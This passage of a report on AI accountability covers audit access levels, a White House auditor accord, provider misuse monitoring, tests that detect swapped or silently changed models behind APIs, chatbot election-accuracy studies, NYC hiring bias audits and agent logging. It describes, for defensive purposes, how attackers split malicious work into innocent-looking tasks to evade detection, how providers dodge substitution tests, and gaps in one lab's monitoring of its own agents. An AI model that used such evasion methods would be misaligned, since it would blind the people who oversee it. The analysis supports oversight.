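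| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through its API, its written reasoning, some internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
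| AAL-3, high | All models with their weights, training data, internal communications about safety | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

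Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, and both dates in the table assume that large investments begin soon. The main obstacle is that an auditor at the higher levels must know that nothing important is missing, while at the lower levels she can simply assess what the company shows her. She could miss a single safety feature being switched off, for example, or somebody carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One proposed remedy is to account for all the computing power a company uses, so that an undisclosed training run would show up as a gap, but this is still difficult to do reliably.

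The reason to audit the whole company, and not only its models, is the risk of what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about what she examined but wrong about the company. She may inspect the flagship model while the company runs a riskier one internally, or examine a well-protected public service while the weights sit on a poorly protected server. The company may change a filter the week after she leaves. Components that are safe alone may also be dangerous in combination, as when a model that gives harmless answers in a chat gets access to a bank account.

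The last two errors also apply to the payment agent. An auditor might have cleared the model for answering questions about invoices before the agent software company let it pay them. Even a good audit of the model developer would not have covered the approval step. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits of developers must be accompanied by checks on particular uses, although they think a downstream audit is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

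An AAL-1 auditor has only a few weeks and would probably spend them on cyberattacks and biological weapons before forged invoices. Her report could still help in a negligence case. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies show that they took reasonable care when they adopted an AI system. If courts agree, a company might present a favourable AAL-1 report as if it covered every risk. Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, because the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less.

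### Secrecy and payment

Developers object that deep access could expose their trade secrets, customers' data or model weights. This objection is serious because a thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Export controls and privacy law may also restrict what some auditors can see.

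Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on locked-down computers, under contracts that penalise leaks, and different auditors can see different parts of the information. The public can read a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, while the board and in some cases regulators get the full report. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

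This answers the objection well for documents, interviews and most source code. It is less convincing for direct access to the weights of the most capable models, since even one leak could not be undone. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system in which the company can't see the auditor's tests and the auditor can't copy the model, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

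Paying auditors without compromising their independence may be a harder problem than secrecy. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient even when her fee doesn't depend on the result, because she wants to be hired again. In AI, she may also need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients.

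Other professions often consider an auditor's independence threatened once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor charging $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need at least $10 million in yearly fees to stay within the 10% limit. An auditor that worked only for six developers, each paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

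They would also make auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditor and developer, and answer to an oversight body that can revoke their credentials. For AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The money could come from insurers, regulators or an industry levy, but there is little evidence yet on which arrangement works best. Insurers seem promising because they lose money if their auditors miss a serious risk. But they would care mainly about the harms they cover, and many are trying to exclude AI from coverage altogether.

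Auditors also face legal risks. They are much smaller than the companies they examine, and if they might have to pay for a large AI accident, they could refuse to audit the riskiest models, which need auditing most. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as victims can still claim against the developer or the auditor.

Several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if developers followed its advice. This calls for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but it makes their admission that the higher levels are out of reach more credible.

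### The White House accord

Six American developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have promised to hire outside auditors. They signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and in early December agreed on deadlines for carrying it out. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

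*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, adds that the controls should stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is directly relevant to agents. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January.

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd, because an auditor needs a standard to compare a company with, but the companies can hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. If a company appoints its auditor on the last permitted day, the board committee will have at most a month of the auditor's work to consider, which is near the short end of the range for an AAL-1 audit. The dated commitments don't specify what the auditor may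 see, who else gets the report, or how to keep the auditor independent of the company that hires it.

The companies have some published reviews to build on. In 2025 METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, including the company's methods and test results. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. In another review, METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. OpenAI let outsiders criticise drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released. At the end of 2025, though, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

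## Monitoring of AI services

An audit describes a system as it was while the auditor had access. The company hosting the payment agent's model can change the model a day later, and a fraudster can open an account there at any time. Service monitoring continuously measures how a running AI service behaves and how people use it. Providers, who can read every request, use it to catch customers who misuse their models. Outsiders use it to check whether a provider still delivers what it advertised, though they usually see only the answers they get back.

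### Looking for misuse in usage patterns

If the fraudster used a hosted model to write his forged invoice, the host processed the forgery. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies renting out AI models look for signs of misuse in how customers use them. Typical services at the time included face recognition and translation. An office that checks its staff's faces at the door sends the same few dozen faces every day, whereas a customer who sends thousands of new faces an hour may be running mass surveillance. The provider can notice this pattern without knowing what the customer's product is.

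*Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a 2021 follow-up by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, sets out the choices a provider has to make. The provider can read the content of requests or only the metadata, such as their number and timing. It can search for known traits of misuse or for anything unusual. It can study each customer separately or compare customers. It also has to decide how long to keep the records.

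These choices would matter a good deal for detecting forged invoices. An account that produces twenty invoices a day looks like a small business in the metadata, but the content might show twenty company names and one bank account number. If the fraudster sends his forgeries to fifty firms whose agents run on the same host, each firm's traffic looks normal, and only a comparison across customers, the most intrusive kind of analysis, reveals the shared bank account number.

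Large providers now do much of this monitoring. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how its Azure service uses classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to detect harmful content in prompts and outputs and rate its severity. The system also looks for recurring behaviour. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early account of the company's practice, describes automated actions when a customer crosses a threshold, and people who review unusual cases and check the classifiers. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API.

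Some providers also publish threat reports. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since early 2024. The next month, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent, which is a good reason to study patterns of use. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them. But these reports cover only the misuse that a provider caught, so outsiders cannot work out what share it missed.

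A provider can also take a milder measure than banning a customer. Techdirt, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 would move users suspected of misuse to a less capable alternative. Days after the release, the US government put export controls on the model because of a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), and Anthropic shut off access. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

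### False alarms and privacy

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host has 1,000,000 accounts and fraudsters run 100 of them. Its classifier flags 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of the honest customers, which is 90 fraudsters and 9,999 honest customers. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts is fraudulent. If the host banned them all, it would cut off about 111 honest customers for each fraudster. If its staff instead spent ten minutes reviewing each flagged account, they would need about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

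A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 fraudsters and about 100 honest customers flagged, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two classifiers that read the same prompts would probably wrongly flag the same accountants, whose agents handle invoices from hundreds of companies. An identity check helps more at this stage because it relies on different evidence, although a fraudster can use a stolen ID.

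The other main objection is customers' privacy. The accounting firm's requests contain its clients' financial information, and those clients never agreed to the host's terms. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks that American law generally gives companies enough flexibility to monitor their services when necessary, although the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts them. Even when monitoring is lawful, the firm may not know who is reading its clients' invoices.

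A host could analyse metadata for everyone and read content only after a flag. This seems a reasonable default, but it would miss the shared bank account number. Deleting records quickly protects clients from a data breach, but it can destroy the only copy of what the agent received and how it replied, which the client who lost €200,000 would need. A host that reads more also takes on some legal risk, because the UKJT considers liability for misuse more likely where a company should have used its power to prevent that misuse.

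### Asking the same questions again

The simplest way to monitor a service from outside is to ask it the same questions regularly and compare the results. The agent software company could send its 300 test forgeries to the hosted model every week. If the model accepts 3 one week and 6 the next, the difference could easily be due to chance. A rise from 3 to 15 would be very unlikely if the service had not changed.

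In an early study of this kind, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that this approach takes thousands of queries, and that the study did not look for silent changes because the versions were openly different. A later project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

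### Is it the advertised model?

A host can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights less precisely) or by quietly running a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for detecting such changes. In the paper's main simulations, the tester uses 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage. She collects ten continuations of each prompt from the service and ten from the original weights, which she runs herself. She then counts how often two continuations of the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position.

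The distance between the two sets of answers is the average overlap within the original's answers, plus the average overlap within the service's answers, minus twice the average overlap between the two sets. With invented overlaps of 12, 14 and 10 positions, the distance would be 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. It should be about zero for identical models. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, she shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ by that much.

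With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as quantization and watermarking. Even when it could compare only characters, it detected all swaps between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four Llama models in summer 2024, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

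Nobody outside the developer has the original weights of a closed model, so outside testers must use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this method to test three shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, in eight model configurations. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official model's on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

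A difference doesn't prove dishonesty either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested its audit on known changes, with a sample size of 80. In the table, temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's wording is.

| What changed | Share of audits that flagged it | Estimated share of answers from another model |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 78% | 53% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 61% | 14% |
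| Temperature set to zero | 60% | 30% |
| Temperature raised a lot | 30% | 11% |
| Temperature changed slightly | 8% | 4% |

The paper emphasises the contrast between an estimated share of 53% for a different model and 4% for a slight change in temperature. But the audit also flagged 61% of the changes in reasoning effort, which seems at least as important. A customer who sees only a flag can hardly tell whether the provider switched models or changed how long the same model thinks. The estimated share distinguishes these cases better, although it was only about half when the model had been completely replaced. Less reasoning also saves the provider money and can make the answers worse, so the customer might reasonably complain about either change.

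*API-TAIL* (2026) examines a provider that replaces only some of the answers. If it replaces 5%, a sample of 80 answers contains four replaced ones on average. At 1%, about 45% of such samples contain none. The paper also notes that providers rarely document their choice of temperature, default instructions or software, so comparing a service with a single reference set-up confuses honest choices with substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests resold access to 16 models, also treats mixed routing separately from full substitution.

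Providers can also try to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes earlier work in which they succeeded by substituting models at random or by treating benchmark questions differently. A tester can reduce the risk of different treatment by using ordinary requests from her own work, such as real invoices with the names removed.

### Silent changes

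An AI service can change even if no one replaces its model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways this can happen: fine-tuning, quantization, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), further reinforcement learning and new system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation).

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect such changes. They send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, partly because servers process many requests together, so the researchers compare averages over many requests. In laboratory tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method scored an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for model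 equality testing. Checking a service hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 instead of $146.

They used it to check 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a company using one endpoint could expect an unexplained change about every 14 months. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

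Nobody confirmed these suspected changes. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, returned the probabilities it needs. Providers can also make the method harder to use. For example, in September 2025, OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from some models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

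Even so, the agent software company could run such a check at little cost and repeat its invoice tests whenever the results changed, although the AI Act doesn't require this for a payment agent.

### Seven chatbots and the midterms

Before the November 2026 US elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the firm Dewey Digital put voters' questions to seven AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The firm took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October, it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

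In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. She judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

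In November, NPR reported the companies' replies in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters". Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface.

This objection is plausible. On a company's website, a model usually works with a system prompt, filters and perhaps special instructions about elections, while a developer who uses the API may get none of these. A wrong answer could therefore come from the model's old training data, from the service around it, or from the way the testers reached it. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) mention the same problem as a limitation of their test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026. Of the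 English answers to ordinary voting questions, 12% were wrong or outdated. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 64%, so here too ChatGPT's model did better than Claude's. But they reached both models through APIs, so their result can't show how much it matters whether a model is tested through the website or the API.

The testers replied to Anthropic that they got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the safeguards either were active on the website but did little for these questions, or were inactive there too. Anthropic would be responsible in both cases, because it runs both the website and the model. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers the testers compared. With 100 answers from each interface, a standard significance test would miss a real difference between 33% and 20% more than 40% of the time.

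To separate the possible causes, a tester would have to change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Website and developer interface, same questions, same day | The service's instructions, filters or safeguards |
| Web search on and off | The search, or the pages it finds |
| Same interface, a month apart | A change at the provider, or in the election rules |
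| Same answers, second team of graders | The testers' standard of accuracy |

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers in autumn 2025 and in none the following January and February. Gardner's figure for October 2026 is one in ten. The tests used different questions, states and graders, so the figures can't show whether ChatGPT improved and then got worse.

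Even if Anthropic is right about the interface, that would only partly excuse it. A company that builds a voting assistant on the API would get the version without the safeguards and would have to add its own. The important question is then whether Anthropic had told developers this, which cannot be determined from test answers.

### Whose decision it was

Outside tests are much better at showing that a service changed, and when, than at showing why. States United noticed that around 2 February 2026, Google's AI search feature began to answer election questions with only lists of links. Before the change, 55.6% of its written summaries had mentioned a state's official election website, and none of the link lists did. When the researchers asked Google AI why, its answer mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. That answer is weak evidence of the real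 reason, as is an agent's account of its own decisions.

xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong three times in 2025 after somebody changed its system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues note that xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Users could see the strange answers and when they started, but they had only xAI's word for who was behind them.

The accounting firm's client would have the same difficulty. Hourly checks might show that the hosted model changed three days before the agent paid the forged invoice. The model developer could have released an update, or the host could have quantized the model to save money. The change might also have had nothing to do with the payment. To find out, the client would need the host's record of what it installed and who approved it. The client would also need the forged invoice rerun on the old version, if the host still has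 that version.

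## Field studies of organisations that deploy AI

The accounting firm would have to explain why it let an agent pay out €200,000 unchecked, even if the host could prove that it never changed the model. An assessor visiting the firm would ask why it chose this product and whether the seller meant the product to pay bills without approval. She would also ask whether the firm tested it on its own clients' invoices, since an agent that works well on large suppliers' standard forms may do badly on a small builder's handwritten ones. She would find out who could stop a payment and whether that person had time to check it. She would read the firm's records and complaints to see whether anyone had reported an earlier mistake and what the firm changed afterwards.

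Three instruments help answer these questions:

| Instrument | What the deployer has to produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, which Article 27 of the AI Act will require from some deployers | A written account of possible harms and the planned response | It is mostly a forecast |
| Bias audit | Figures showing how often the system selects people from different groups | It covers only the groups and decisions that the auditor measures |
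| Oversight records | For each case, the system's output, the reviewer's decision and reasons, and any complaint or correction | Somebody has to keep them at the time |

The evidence is best for bias audits in hiring, because New York City makes employers publish them.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day.

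The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose the accounting firm's New York office uses such a tool to sort applicants for bookkeeping jobs. The tool advances 100 of the 200 men who apply (50%) and 35 of the 100 women (35%). The impact ratio for women is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

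American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. The firm could publish its ratio of 0.70 and comply fully, although a rejected applicant might then use the figure against it under other laws. The city's rules also leave much to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors largely decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

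### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the audits in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would, spending at most 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

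The students had no way to establish whether the law covered all 391 employers, so it does not follow that about 95% of them broke it. Galdón-Clavell (2026) comes close to that conclusion in *Applied and Filtered* when she describes them all as "covered employers". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and two companies with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

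Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether one was required. The employer may not use an AI hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted an audit somewhere hard to find, and two of the employers that replied did supply audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had stopped using the tools.

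An employer may also have paid for an audit and withheld it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors told the same research group in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had declined to publish. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold a poor result, because a year of maximum daily fines for one violation comes to $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost far more.

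### Who checks the employers

The New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", even though a regulator can ask questions that a student with a web browser can't. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

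The department accepted most of the recommendations. One was to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. This would address null compliance directly, because an inspector who watches recruiters at work can judge how much weight they give the score.

The department also has more capacity than before. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. He has also prioritised pricing and subscriptions, so it is uncertain how much of this effort will go into hiring tools.

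New York City has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) notes that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### What a published audit can miss

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024. Over hundreds of hours of searching, they found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with nine out of 386, because it counts audits, and an audit with many ratios is included if just one of them is low.

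Some of the audits could not have detected bias. The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores. Random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose another 60 people applied to the accounting firm without stating their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 35/160, or about 22%, and their impact ratio 0.44. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 95/160, or about 59%, and the ratio 1.19. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds in this way and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if they assumed the worst about every group. When they assumed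 instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about audits that some vendors present as proof of fairness.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the vendor combines the accounting firm's applicants with those of a warehouse company:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
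|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | 100 of 200 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse company | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 555 of 1,100 (50.5%) | 1.00 |

The accounting firm could post the pooled result, and a woman who applied there would see a result suggesting that the tool treats men and women almost identically. Gerchick and colleagues point out that readers often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Several employers' reports contained identical figures.

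*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and one of the vendor's models used the results to recommend them for a position or not. Across the whole dataset, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when positions were analysed separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference against Black applicants. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

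The 10.6% figure is corrected for testing hundreds of positions, and would be 17.6% without that correction. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the true extent is unknown, though the researchers expect that they undercounted. The vendor supplied the data but could not veto the results.

American guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so the relevant figures are the separate ones for each job. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana, one of the researchers, says that the hiring firm is legally exposed, not the vendor, although the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday are trying to hold a vendor liable as well. An employer that relies on its vendor's pooled audit therefore takes a risk that it could measure cheaply using data on its own applicants.

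### Do reviewers correct the system?

Employers often respond to such findings by saying that a person makes the final decision. To measure how often that person catches the system's errors, a researcher needs to know what the system recommended, what the person decided, and which of them was right. Recent field studies of hiring have only some of this information, so they do not give that rate.

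Bommasani and colleagues had the recommendations but not the employers' decisions. They infer that "not recommended" meant rejected because each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read. This is a reasonable inference. The models did not recommend about 1,000 of these applicants, and a recruiter spending two minutes on each would need about 33 hours to review them. Bommasani and colleagues also cite earlier research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted 18–31% of the candidates ranked in the bottom half. People do depart from a ranking when they have time, although that doesn't show that their choices were better.

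Galdón-Clavell, who runs an audit firm, studied a service in which people were much more involved. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses the commercial platform TalentClue to find candidates for employers. An analyst reads the vacancy, chooses search terms and filters, looks through the resulting profiles and draws up a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

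Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs paying €15,000–24,000 and about 1 for lower-paid jobs. People aged 55 and over, who are 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

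The analysts' involvement did not prevent these gaps, but it is impossible to say whether they caused them, reduced them or passed them on. Nobody had recorded which search terms or filters the analysts used (the platform let them filter by sex and age), whom the search left out, or why an analyst dropped a candidate. TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditor how it ranks people. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so the gaps could partly reflect who was suited to which job.

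The trend over time is just as hard to explain. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates also roughly halved for everyone, which by itself would have cut the gap to roughly 3.25 points. The rest of the improvement could have come from fairer analysts, a change to the platform or a different mix of applicants. Field data like these can show how large a disparity was and when it changed. To find the cause, the agency could have given the same vacancy to two analysts, or repeated their searches without the filters.

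The study also shows how funding conditions can narrow an impact assessment. Galdón-Clavell began with twelve categories of risk and identified privacy and governance as worth following up, but she did not assess either because the conditions of the funding restricted her to bias and fairness.

### A named person in the loop

At Barcelona Activa, putting a named person in charge provided very little of the explanation that accountability requires. One analyst handled each vacancy, so the agency could in principle tell a rejected candidate who had left her off the shortlist. But the analyst could not have explained how the platform ranked her, and would have had to reconstruct the search from memory. Supervisors could not compare one analyst's decisions with another's.

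In New York, involving a person in hiring decisions can even reduce what outsiders learn about the tool an employer uses. If an employer says its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than the CV, it can decide that the law doesn't cover the tool and publish nothing. What it says about its recruiters may be true, but job seekers can't check it.

A reviewer is more useful if she has the time, information and authority to disagree with the system, and if somebody checks whether she does. A deployer can appoint an overseer as Article 26 of the AI Act requires and still not know whether she catches mistakes. An accounting firm could find out by adding 20 forged invoices to its bookkeeper's approval queue over a few months, with the transfers blocked. If she stopped only five, the firm would know that its approval step wasn't working, and it could check whether she missed more on days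 when she had more payments to approve.

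## Recording and monitoring what agents do

The accounting firm needs records to find out what its agent did, and somebody has to set up the recording before anything goes wrong. If the bookkeeper approves a forged invoice, by contrast, the firm can ask her afterwards what she looked at.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

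An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. When the payment agent sends an order to the bank, the identifier could be a line in the header of the request. The identifier's designers must decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" with details of the underlying model, the agent's tools, permissions and goal, and the people and companies behind it. The bank could then refuse agents that don't meet its security standards, and the client would know whom to approach after a loss.

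In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block or pause them. Chan and colleagues compare this to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud. Because the software has to decide immediately, real-time monitoring works best for clear rules such as spending limits. A monitor doesn't have to store anything. Storing nothing protects privacy but leaves investigators with no record to examine later.

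Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues discuss logs kept by the company that runs the agent and by the providers of the tools it uses. In the payment case, the bank is one of these providers. Its record of the payment order is valuable because none of the four companies behind the agent controls that record.

Recording and monitoring are easiest when a company runs the agent for its users. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers bypasses that company. Chan and colleagues suggest that providers of computing power could monitor the largest deployments of this kind, but a fraudster with one small agent would escape notice.

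Companies have since built much of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its web requests, and the internet company Cloudflare verifies signed agents for websites that use its services. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so stolen credentials can't be used elsewhere. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is developing common terms for recording agents' actions, which should make it easier to combine logs from different companies.

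A signature is much more reliable than asking an agent whether it is human, as JPMorgan Chase's website terms do. But it proves only that the request came from a particular company's agent. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites, argues that agents should also carry proof of what their user has allowed them to do. The bank could then see that the agent works for the accounting firm and may pay at most €10,000 at a time.

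Monitoring still has weaknesses even at the leading developers. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in the system that one AI laboratory used to monitor its own agents.

### A log of the forged invoice

Suppose the payment agent had kept a full log, and had asked another company's fraud-checking agent about the invoice before paying. The relevant part might look like this:

| Entry | What the log records | Whom it would implicate |
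|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settings: payment limit €250,000; approval step off (the default) | The accounting firm, which never turned the step on, and the agent software company, which chose the default |
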